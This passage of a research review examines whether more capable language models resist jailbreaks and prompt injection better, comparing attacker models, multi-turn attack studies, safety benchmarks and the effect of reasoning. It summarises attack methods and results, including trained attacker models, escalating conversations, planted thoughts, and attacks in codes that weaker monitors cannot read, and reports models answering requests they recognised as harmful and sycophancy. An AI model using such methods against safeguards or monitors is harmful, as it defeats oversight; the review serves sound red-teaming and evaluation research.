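Opus was the best attacker against every target and also the easiest target for every attacker. Grok was the worst attacker and the hardest target. When a model attacks a copy of itself, the capability gap is zero, yet the success rate was 0% for Grok, 28% for Qwen and 65% for Opus. The formula fits these results only if each target has a very different *b*, and then *b* explains more of the results than the gap does.

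Opus may be easy to persuade because it takes arguments seriously, or because Anthropic put less effort into training it to refuse essays on topics such as creationism. The differences between topics support the second explanation. Opus wrote an essay against evolution in all 30 of its conversations on that topic but never wrote one denying the Holocaust. In many of its essays on climate change, it also insisted on a note calling the text one-sided advocacy. Qwen, which was both the judge and one of the contestants, ignored these notes.

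Some of the low rates reflect the attacker's own refusals. Qwen sometimes refused to argue for Holocaust denial or racial hierarchies, so its failures on those topics are weak evidence that the targets resist manipulation. A commercial model may therefore be less dangerous as an attacker than its general ability suggests, unless someone has removed its safety training.

### What makes a good attacker?

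Nogueira and colleagues' results fit the claim that stronger models attack better, but three models from three developers are too few to separate the effect of capability from other differences between the models. Other studies show that an attacker needs more than general ability.

The worst of Hagendorff and colleagues' four attackers was also a very large model. Qwen3 235B got the highest harm score on only 12.9% of the requests against any target, while DeepSeek-R1 managed 90% and Grok 3 Mini 87.1%. Qwen often revealed its strategy to the target, and sometimes got confused about its role and tried to prevent the attack. Neither mistake would show up in a test of general knowledge. (The study's headline success rate of 97% counts a request if any attacker broke any target, which gives each request 36 chances.)

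*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight attackers on a different task, getting Llama 3.1 models to give unfaithful answers, which are errors but not usually harmful. The best attacker was Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, which succeeded 10.3% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 13.0% against the 70-billion one. Within two model families, though, the larger attacker did better. Against the smaller target, the success rate rose from 2.5% to 4.2% when the attacker was Llama 3.1 70B instead of 8B, and from 4.9% to 6.7% when it was Qwen2 72B instead of 7B. Bigger attackers may well be better, all else being equal, but differences between families can outweigh the effect of size.

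A good method can also make up for a weak attacker. In Novikova and colleagues' HarmBench test, replacing the small Mistral attacker with the large one raised ActorAttack's average success rate across the six targets from about 9% to 11% and GOAT's from 7% to 10%. It lowered Crescendo's from 8% to 4%, and Crescendo did worse on every target. R³, whose attacker keeps a short record of what has failed and why, averaged about 25% with the small model. Novikova and colleagues conclude that the information an attacker works from matters more than the attacker's size. They tested only two attackers, both from early 2024, so the results don't show whether this holds for today's models.

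Training a model specifically to attack also makes its attacks more successful. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that reads each reply and decides when it has succeeded. Its first attempt worked on an average of 59.6% of HarmBench requests against four models with strong safety training, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra. That was 13.8 percentage points higher than the best earlier method.

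OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a similar approach to prompt injection, using an internal attacking model. The company trained GPT-Red together with a group of defending models, rewarding the attacker when an injection worked and the defenders when they resisted and finished their original job. In a test of ten data-theft scenarios, GPT-Red then succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5, which had only written instructions to attack. By the end of its training, GPT-Red could successfully attack nearly every model OpenAI tried, up to and including GPT-5.5.

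OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. A capability gap can't easily explain this change, because GPT-5.6 was trained against this particular attacker. According to the technical paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), the new model also generalises to much harder attacks than those it was trained on. This is similar to the result of the Red Queen defence.

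### Will people still be able to break future models?

Panfilov and colleagues predict from their curve that human red-teamers will become less and less effective, because a person's ability is roughly fixed while the target models keep improving. Part of this premise looks sound, since the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models are rapidly overtaking human experts on tests of ability.

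The clearest evidence for the forecast comes from GPT-Red. OpenAI had people and GPT-Red each attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. People found a working attack in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%, which shows that people miss many weaknesses that a trained attacker model can find. Showing that people are getting worse at finding them would require testing the same people against a series of targets.

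*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) comes closer to that. Xander Davies leads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before and after release. The team looks for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests. Finding one took about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later, but the team had broken every model it had tried.

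Both results can be true because the studies allow attackers different amounts of effort. In the earlier example, an attack that works 5% of the time has a 72% chance of succeeding within 25 tries. If the target becomes 42 times harder to break (the ratio of seven hours to ten minutes), that chance falls to about 3%, and the attacker needs 840 independent tries on average. In a study limited to 25 tries, the attack would seem to have almost stopped working, but a team that kept trying would still get through.

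Davies disagrees with the forecast's explanation for the extra difficulty. He attributes it mainly to companies' investment in safety training and separate filters, and much less to models getting smarter. His best evidence comes from a single model. His team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, which the developer had worked hard to block, and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The target's general ability, and therefore the capability gap, was the same in both cases.

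He also points to the weak link between GPQA scores and robustness in a public competition, apparently the one Dziemian and colleagues describe. This is a fair test of the forecast because the attackers' own ability can't explain much of the difference between weak and strong models. If capability were the main protection, the strong models should have resisted attacks far better. However, the contest used prompt injections, which may follow a different pattern from persuasion.

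People have kept breaking new models since then. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that almost never falls for GPT-Red's direct injections. Resistance to one trained attacker evidently doesn't extend to every kind of attack. But breaking the best models can be expensive. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that a universal jailbreak for Sol or Claude Fable 5 would cost at least $14,000.

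The forecast also assumes that people attack models without automated tools. Many now use such tools, so an attacker's ability isn't fixed. Davies's team has used a custom algorithm to send a model thousands of prompts, and in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Attacking models can also find weaknesses with no expert directing them. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with automated attacks, most of which used a list of 7,826 harmful goals. It counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five judging models agreed. Opus 4.8 gave 1,315 such answers, Fable 5 gave 620 and Fable 5.1 gave 1,282. These totals can't be used to rank the models, because one set of attacks on Fable 5 was incomplete and Fable 5.1 faced a different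 attacker. Nearly all the successes came from attacks that rewrote the prompt after a refusal, usually within the first one or two rewrites. Human attackers may well stop outperforming automated ones, but the target models would still be at risk from people who use automated attackers.

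## Do the most capable models do worst when model families are compared?

The studies of attacker skill did not establish whether capable targets resist attacks because they are capable or because their developers spend more on safety training. Two studies of multi-turn attacks help answer this because each ran the same attacks on models from at least five companies. If capability made models easier to manipulate and every developer did safety training equally well, the largest and newest models should have done worst.

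### Ten models, from 12 billion to a trillion parameters

Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, attacked ten models from eight developers. In the TEMPEST method, an attacking model (here DeepSeek V3.1) holds up to six conversations of at most five turns each about the same harmful request. It drops the conversations that go badly and changes tactics in the others. Young used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. The attack success rate is the share of these requests for which at least one conversation produced a fully harmful reply.

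Most of the targets use only some of their parameters for each token, so the table gives both total and active parameters.

| Target | Total parameters | Active parameters | Success rate | Messages sent to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 12 billion | 100% | 306 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 78% | 8,038 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 73% | 7,974 |
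| MiniMax M2 | 230 billion | 10 billion | 55% | 4,260 |
| GLM-4.6 | 357 billion | 32 billion | 99% | 2,409 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 96% | 3,318 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 99% | 715 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 100% | 115 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 97% | 1,269 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 42% | 2,804 |

The attacks succeeded on 96% to 100% of the requests against six of the models, and on 42% to 78% against the other four. They succeeded every time against both Gemma 3, the smallest model by total size, and Mistral Large 3, which is 56 times larger. Young concludes that size does not predict robustness. Across the ten models, the correlation between size and success rate was −0.12, and a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance 74% of the time.

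That near-zero correlation depends heavily on Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of Kimi K2 that reasons at length before it answers. Young reports the same −0.12 when that model is excluded, but the table's figures for the other nine models give about +0.49, meaning that larger models tended to be more vulnerable. Chance would produce a correlation that strong about 18% of the time. With active parameters instead of total size, the correlation is about +0.72, which chance would produce about 3% of the time.

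This still isn't good evidence that size makes models vulnerable. The three models with the fewest active parameters come from two developers, OpenAI and MiniMax. If those two took more care over safety training, their models would look safe for a reason unrelated to size. The only two models of different sizes from the same family, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, differ by 5 points, and with 100 requests each, chance could easily produce a gap that small.

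The attack also did not send every model the same number of messages. The search stops when it succeeds, which explains why Mistral Large 3 received barely more than one message per request. But Kimi K2 Thinking received only 2,804 messages, compared with 7,974 for gpt-oss-120b, even though the attack failed more often on Kimi. The method drops conversations that score badly, so the search may end early when a model refuses flatly. Some of Kimi's apparent strength could come from the search ending sooner.

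A single success rate can also hide large differences between topics within one model. Against MiniMax M2, the attack worked on one of ten requests involving violence and seven of ten involving privacy. Young suspects that the developer trained the model more on some topics than on others. If so, the model doesn't have one overall level of robustness that its size could predict.

### How much depends on the judge?

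DeepSeek V3.1 was the attacker, one of the targets, and the judge, which scored each reply for harm from 1 to 10. Young checked its scores by having Llama Guard 3, a much smaller model, judge a random sample of 500 conversations. The two models' judgments matched for 78.8% of them.

Raw agreement is flattering, because two judges who call most replies harmful will often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

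**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Young reports a kappa of 0.537, which implies a chance agreement of about 54%. The judges' agreement was therefore a little over halfway between chance and perfect.

The two judges disagreed on 106 conversations. DeepSeek labeled 74 of these harmful and Llama Guard labeled the other 32 harmful, so DeepSeek counted 42 more harmful conversations, or 8.4% of the sample. A judge that labels too many conversations harmful inflates the success rates, although Young argues that DeepSeek's higher count strengthens the findings. An error of 8.4 percentage points can't explain the difference between 42% and 97%, but it could easily explain a 5-point gap, especially if the judge is more lenient with some targets than others, as Song and colleagues found with Llama and OpenAI models. No people checked the sample, so it isn't clear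 which judge was more accurate.

The threshold for success also affects the comparison. Young counted only a score of 10 as a success. A harmful reply that was incomplete or came with heavy caveats scored an 8 or 9 and counted as a partial success. Lowering the threshold to 8 would hardly change the rates for the six most vulnerable models, which are already close to 100%, but it could raise the rates for the other four. A strict threshold tends to make models that hedge look more different from models that comply fully. Other studies used different thresholds. Das and colleagues accepted a 4 out of 5, and Isak and Dressman accepted half of a checklist.

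An automated grader can mislead even a developer testing its own models. When the fast version of GPT-5.2 scored lower than its predecessor on a jailbreak test, OpenAI looked into the errors. Some were the grader's mistakes, and the rest seemed to reflect a real decline on requests for help with illicit activities.

### Fifteen closed models from five companies

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 models whose developers don't release the weights. Both researchers work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models are unsafe on their own. They tested each model with 2,006 single prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks, without the extra filters a finished product might have. The success rate is the share of prompts, or of multi-turn attacks, that achieved the attacker's goal. The table shows nine of the models.

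| Target | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

The multi-turn attacks succeeded 73.35% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and 16.20% against Claude Opus 4.6, though all three were leading models from their developers. Differences in general capability are unlikely to explain such large gaps. The developer also mattered more than the style of attack. Averaged over all the models, success rates for five multi-turn strategies ranged only from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role play. Within each strategy, success rates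 for the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points.

Conley and Chang conclude that single-prompt scores poorly predict how well a model will resist attacks in conversation. This is a fair warning to buyers, since someone choosing between Nova 2 Lite and Gemini 3 Pro on single-prompt scores alone would pick Gemini, which failed far more often in conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that in an earlier Cisco study of eight open models, multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-prompt attacks.

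But comparing the two columns doesn't show what conversation adds to an attack, because the single prompts and the conversations came from separate collections, with different tactics and categories of harm. Against the Nova models, the conversations succeeded half as often as the single prompts. Extra turns alone shouldn't cause that, since an attacker who can hold a conversation could always open with the best single prompt. Either the conversations were weaker attacks or the Nova models lost track of them, as some small models did in the Red Queen study, but Conley and Chang's data don't show which.

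The multi-turn figures are also less precise than their decimals suggest. Conley and Chang calculated their margins of error as if every attack were independent, but each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average. A model that has given in once in a conversation may be more likely to do so again, so the effective sample size per model could be closer to the number of conversations (about 97) than to the number of attacks (466).

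### Do siblings line up by capability?

The 15 models include four groups of models that share a developer and generation. The table gives the multi-turn success rates. The study left out larger models from Amazon's first Nova generation, such as Nova Pro.

| Family | Largest tested | Middle | Smallest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.68% | 12.18% (Mini) | 12.61% (Nano) |
| Claude 4.5 | 11.16% (Opus) | 12.97% (Sonnet) | 13.53% (Haiku) |
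| Claude 4.6 | 16.20% (Opus) | – | 13.36% (Sonnet) |
| Nova | 28.87% (Lite) | – | 30.85% (Micro) |

Only the GPT-5.4 family has a large gap, with the most capable model about twice as vulnerable as the smaller ones. Even if each conversation counted only once, chance would produce a difference that wide between GPT-5.4 and Mini only about 2% of the time. Mini and Nano did about equally well, though, so vulnerability didn't rise steadily with size.

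Conley and Chang don't separate compliance from competence, so GPT-5.4 may have complied more often or may only have been better at producing what the attacker wanted.

The order reverses in the Claude 4.5 family, where the most capable model was the safest. Opus and Haiku differ by only 2.4 points, which could easily be chance, but Dziemian and colleagues found the same order in their prompt injection competition, which makes the result a little more believable. In Claude 4.6, the larger model did slightly worse, and the two Nova models were nearly equal.

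Newer models weren't consistently safer either. The success rate rose from 11.16% to 16.20% between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and fell from 28.87% to 7.89% between Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate by 45 percentage points, more than any difference between sibling models or between generations in the study.

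### What developers report about their newest models

These models are no longer the most advanced. Much of the evidence on the models of late 2026 comes from system cards, documents in which developers describe how they tested a model before release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's most capable model when it came out in September. OpenAI tested it with automated attackers that adjust their approach over several turns. To pass at a given number of attempts, the model had to avoid giving unsafe help in all of them. Astra was tested without the separate filters that protect the finished product, and it did better than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI had not used these attackers in Astra's training and says they were quite different from the ones it had used, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognize particular attacks.

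In a separate account of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI says that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate for prompt injections hidden in outside material fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

Some of the comparisons are biased in Astra's favour. OpenAI built a fixed set of jailbreak prompts by having attacking models try to break earlier GPT models. Prompts that broke an old model will usually work less well on a new one, even if the new one has as many weaknesses elsewhere. The multi-turn test is fairer because the attackers could look for each model's own weaknesses.

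Astra is a case where a more capable model was harder to manipulate. OpenAI credits new training methods for this, not the model's greater ability, and Anthropic's results suggest that greater ability isn't enough to make a model harder to manipulate. Anthropic found that, among its Claude models released in 2026, Sonnet 5 performed about as well overall on safety tests as Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 5 was comparable to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but Anthropic found that it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Many of these tests use plain harmful requests rather than elaborate attacks, so they are only a rough guide to how easily a model can be manipulated.

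Scores from successive system cards can't be used to establish a long-term trend. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test questions change over time, and that scores from different cards are generally not comparable. For GPT-5.2, it removed the jailbreak questions that all its models, even the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. This makes the test harder, so a model can score lower than its predecessor did on the original test without being less safe.

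### Developer effort can hide the effect of capability

The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading systems. It expected that more capable ones might resist attacks better even without extra protection, but it has not seen strong evidence of this. Davies cites a weak link between GPQA scores and robustness in a public competition. The institute gives an R² of 0.097 for that link, so differences in GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Because the data come from one of these competitions, the result does not independently confirm what the competitions found.

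Like Davies, the institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to developers' investment. It also points out that companies choose which systems get the most advanced protection. This matters for any comparison between models, because developers have good reason to protect their most capable models best.

Suppose 20% of attacks succeed against a company's small model. With the same safety training, 30% would succeed against a larger model, because it follows the attacker's story better. But the company gives the larger model extra training that halves this rate to 15%. Greater capability made the larger model more vulnerable, and the extra training more than made up for it. An outsider who tests both finished models sees only the 20% and 15% rates, and wrongly concludes that capability made the larger model safer.

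The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If a company tested a small model for months and then rushed out a large one with little safety training, the large model would look more vulnerable whatever the effect of size. Researchers can't tell these cases apart without knowing what training each model received.

Capability is also hard to separate from model generation. GPT-6 Astra is both more capable and newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, so when it does better, the reason may be that OpenAI has had more time to learn from earlier attacks. Young reached the targets through cloud services and could not tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter that the company running it had added. With open models, an attacker can switch off such filters and easily remove the model's trained refusals, so a good result through a cloud service may be weak evidence of how safe the downloaded model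 is.

Filters can also make a more capable model easier to attack. The institute describes an attacker who talks to the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't read. As the main model learns more languages and codes, attackers have more ways to get past the monitor. Improving the main model without improving the monitor could therefore make the system more vulnerable, even if the main model refused just as reliably.

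Adding models to a comparison helps less when they come from the same few developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did, as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Conley and Chang's 15 models come from five companies, so they provide much less information than 15 unrelated models would for separating the effect of capability from the effect of developer.

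### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

Some safety tests make more capable models look safer simply because those models get more of the answers right. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated which tests have this problem. The title refers to presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on its results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score was the weighted combination of results that best captured the differences between models, found with a standard statistical method, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test, where a higher score always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are the same, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that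 one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Understands sentences chosen to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| AdvGLUE | Handles typos and misleading rewordings | 65.5% |
| GCG | Resists prompts with added gibberish | −28.4% |
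| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreak prompts written by people | −31.4% |
| TAP | Resists requests that an attacking model has reworded | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. ETHICS, ANLI and TruthfulQA had higher correlations than that, so a new model's higher score on any of them could simply mean that it is better at answering questions. Ren and colleagues consider a correlation below 40% low, and all three jailbreak tests were below 40%.

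The older robustness tests and the jailbreak tests gave opposite results, although both involve someone trying to make a model fail. A model passes ANLI by understanding a tricky sentence, and more capable models are better at this. To pass a jailbreak test, a model has to refuse a request that it may fully understand. Researchers who measure robustness with classification tasks therefore risk mistaking better comprehension for resistance to manipulation, although Howe and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding models' ordinary errors.

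All three jailbreak correlations are negative, so the more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to attack. With 26 models, chance would produce a correlation as strong as TAP's about 3% of the time, and correlations as strong as the other two more than 10% of the time. The correlations were weaker, between −9.2% and −22.5%, when Ren and colleagues used training compute instead of the capability score. The prompts were fixed in advance and not adapted to each target, so the results don't apply directly to long conversations.

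The sycophancy result may be closer to what happens in a conversation, because an attacker who builds up a false story also relies on the model going along with it. Among these models, the more capable ones were clearly more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred. But agreeing with a user's opinion is different from helping with a crime, which safety training usually targets much more directly.

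The biology test measures how much models know about dangerous biology rather than whether they comply. Its score falls as a model answers more questions correctly, so a strong negative correlation with capability is almost inevitable. In the same group of models, compliance under attack was only weakly related to capability, while the knowledge that a compliant model could provide rose steeply with it.

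This analysis doesn't support the conclusion Conley and Chang draw from it. They cite it as a reason to distrust single-prompt attack success rates, which they say follow capability more than safety, but its three jailbreak tests used single prompts and had low correlations with capability. Single prompts may still be a poor guide to conversations, but the evidence for that has to come from Conley and Chang's own results.

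A reader should therefore check how closely a test's scores correlate with capability before treating a better safety score as progress. If the correlation is high, the score would probably have risen anyway as models became more capable. If it is low, an improvement is more likely to come from safety work, though a low correlation doesn't prove that the test measures anything useful. Comparing two training methods on the same base model avoids much of this problem, because the starting capability is the same.

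These correlations can change as developers change how they train their models, and Ren and colleagues recommend regularly remeasuring them. The models they tested, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, date from 2024 or earlier. In the newer agent competitions, the link between capability and robustness was weak but positive. Developers may have started protecting their strongest models more. But the competitions tested prompt injection instead of ordinary jailbreaks, so the difference may come more from the attacks than from the models.

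## Does reasoning before answering protect a model or expose it?

Comparisons between finished models mix the effects of capability and developer effort. Varying how much a model reasons is one way to separate them. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, which makes it better at mathematics, programming and other hard tasks. Some models let the user switch reasoning off or limit its length, which makes the model less capable without changing its weights or developer.

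Not every comparison isolates the effect of reasoning this well. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a switch that turns reasoning on or off, so the same weights can answer either way. Other comparisons use two separately trained models with the same design. Training a model to reason at length can strengthen or weaken its refusals, separately from any effect of the reasoning itself. Even with a switch, the developer may have done more safety training in one mode than in the other.

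### The largest reported benefits

Two of the cross-company studies include such a pair. Young's multi-turn attack succeeded on 97% of requests against Kimi K2, with an average of 1.6 turns per request, and on 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking, with an average of 17.2. Young treats this as a controlled comparison and says the two models had the same training data. That is doubtful, because they are separate models and one has learned to reason. Some of the 55-point difference could come from safety training that Kimi K2 never received.

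The Grok 4.1 Fast comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. Conley and Chang describe it as one model with a single setting changed, though outsiders can't check what else the setting affects. Turning reasoning on lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 44.83 percentage points and that of single prompts by about 10. The odds of success fell by roughly 90% for multi-turn attacks but only about 40% for single prompts. This fits the idea that reasoning helps a model connect several messages, although the multi-turn and single-prompt tests also used different attacks.

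Young's explanation is that reasoning gives the model a chance to notice a misleading framing. The reasoning becomes part of the text that the model continues, so writing that the user seems to be working towards a forbidden goal makes a refusal more likely. A model that answers at once has to work out the user's purpose and recall the relevant rule before it writes its first word. Neither study examined the reasoning to check whether this happened.

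### What more thinking time did for o1

A stronger test is to vary the amount of reasoning and see whether resistance changes. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. In many of the tests, the models solved mathematics problems and were told to ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attack succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer, so nobody had to judge whether a reply was harmful.

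Many-shot attacks worked better as the prompt grew longer, but at any given length their success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. Commands planted in web pages showed a similar trend. In some of the many-shot tests, the success rate first rose and then fell. Zaremba and colleagues think a model with very little reasoning couldn't work out the pattern the attacker wanted it to follow, and that a little more reasoning made it competent enough to be manipulated before further reasoning made it resistant.

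Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They found 20 successful attacks at each of five reasoning levels, and the researchers then tried each level's attacks at the other four.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
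| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level of reasoning roughly doubled the work an attacker had to do, a much smaller benefit than in the mathematics tests. Each level had only 20 successes, so the differences among the middle levels mean little.

More reasoning did not help when an attacking model could freely reword a harmful request. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, usually by removing the signs of bad intent. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since an informative answer may not break the model's rules once those signs are gone. This is a serious limit because decomposition attacks rely on requests that look innocent. The researchers say a model must be able to tell instructions from data, have rules to follow, know those rules, and apply them to unfamiliar cases, and extra reasoning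 helps only with applying them.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same division in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. As the limit on reasoning rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and its success at keeping a secret key rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed; Qwen3 8B refused about 70% at every length. In the planted-instruction test, the prompt had told the models to ignore other instructions, so they had a clear rule to apply.

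### Models that became less safe

In *The Cost of Thinking*, Yang (2025) tested four Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests on which an attack succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if all three judge models agreed that it was.

| Qwen3 model | Gibberish attack (GCG), reasoning off | Reasoning on | Bad examples in the prompt, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
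|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 79.5% | 88.0% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| 1.7B | 26.0% | 47.5% | 62.5% | 55.5% |
| 4B | 18.5% | 25.5% | 2.5% | 11.0% |
| 8B | 13.0% | 26.0% | 2.0% | 7.5% |

Reasoning made the models easier to attack in seven of the eight comparisons. The larger models were still much safer than the smallest one, with or without reasoning. Yang found that the models often recognised a request as harmful and answered anyway, sometimes because they judged the answer educational. The study's keyword check picked up words from the reasoning as well as the answer. If the three judges also read the reasoning, they might have counted an attack as successful when a model wrote something harmful while thinking and then refused.

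Yang's largest differences come from comparing separate models rather than the same model with reasoning turned on and off. The gibberish attack succeeded 1.0% of the time against Meta's Llama 3 8B and 51.0% against a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on a Llama of the same size. The additional training could have made the model less likely to refuse, even if the reasoning itself did no harm.

Other studies of Qwen3 mostly agree with Yang, but the effect of size is inconsistent. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) used 2,000 harmful requests and found that reasoning raised the rate of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 35.6% at 14 billion, and from 30.9% to 41.5% at 32 billion. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter model was safe 75.6% of the time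 without reasoning and 52.0% with it. But *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning increased the risk only in the smallest and largest Qwen3 models and made the mid-sized ones safer.

Young suggests that studies in which reasoning does harm often use attacks designed to exploit it. That can't explain these results, because gibberish strings and bad examples work on models that don't reason.

### Does the model use the room to think?

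If reasoning protects a model by letting it consider a request, its decision should sometimes change while it reasons. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked for such changes in four open models, including Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given a request the model would refuse and one it would answer, the classifier could tell which was which 84% to 95% of the time. That first token itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the internal state.

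Ri and colleagues then cut off the reasoning after a fifth of its length and had the model write several final answers from that point. The answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts contained a change of direction, such as a turn from caution towards helping, but 71% to 92% of those changes had no measurable effect on the outcome.

An early decision can still be a good one, so the researchers also compared answers with and without reasoning. Between 70% and 97% of requests got the same decision either way. Where decisions changed, three of the models, including Qwen3, answered more harmful requests with reasoning on but wrongly refused fewer harmless ones. gpt-oss-20b did the opposite. Reasoning mostly changed how willing a model was to refuse, without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Counting only successful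 attacks would make reasoning look like a weakness in the three models and a strength in gpt-oss-20b.

Reasoning doesn't reliably improve detection either. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested how well Gemini, Claude and GPT models identify attacks written by someone else. All of them did better without reasoning, though the test allowed only a little reasoning (1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude).

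These results weaken Young's explanation but don't refute it. Ri and colleagues tested models with at most about 20 billion parameters, and only on single prompts. A single prompt often leaves little to infer, whereas a model may recognize the purpose of a gradual conversation only by connecting several messages. Nobody has repeated the experiment on such conversations.

### Reasoning as a weak point

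Reasoning also gives attackers something new to interfere with. Zaremba and colleagues found that attackers could get o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to manipulate, while the larger o1-preview mostly resisted. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical ones. This may be because hard cases take longer, but the researchers also saw models get stuck in unproductive loops, similar to the overthinking that Kothamasu and colleagues suspected in two strong agents.

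*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that larger reasoning models were no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse, at recovering from short irrelevant thoughts planted in their reasoning. Young cites an attack that exploited models' visible reasoning and lowered their refusal rates from 98% to below 2%.

Visible reasoning can be harmful even if the final answer is safe. Each token is another chance for the model to reveal something it shouldn't, and these chances add up. If, for illustration, the chance were 0.01% per token and independent each time, it would be about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. When Wu and colleagues scored only the reasoning, they found that it became less safe as models were allowed to reason for longer. In the injection test, the share of safe reasoning texts from one 14-billion-parameter model fell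 from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The practical danger depends on the attack. A leaked password does harm as soon as someone reads it, but a model can mention a planted command in its reasoning and still ignore it. Hiding the reasoning removes only part of the risk, because some models use tools while they reason and can take a harmful action before they answer.

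### Why the results conflict

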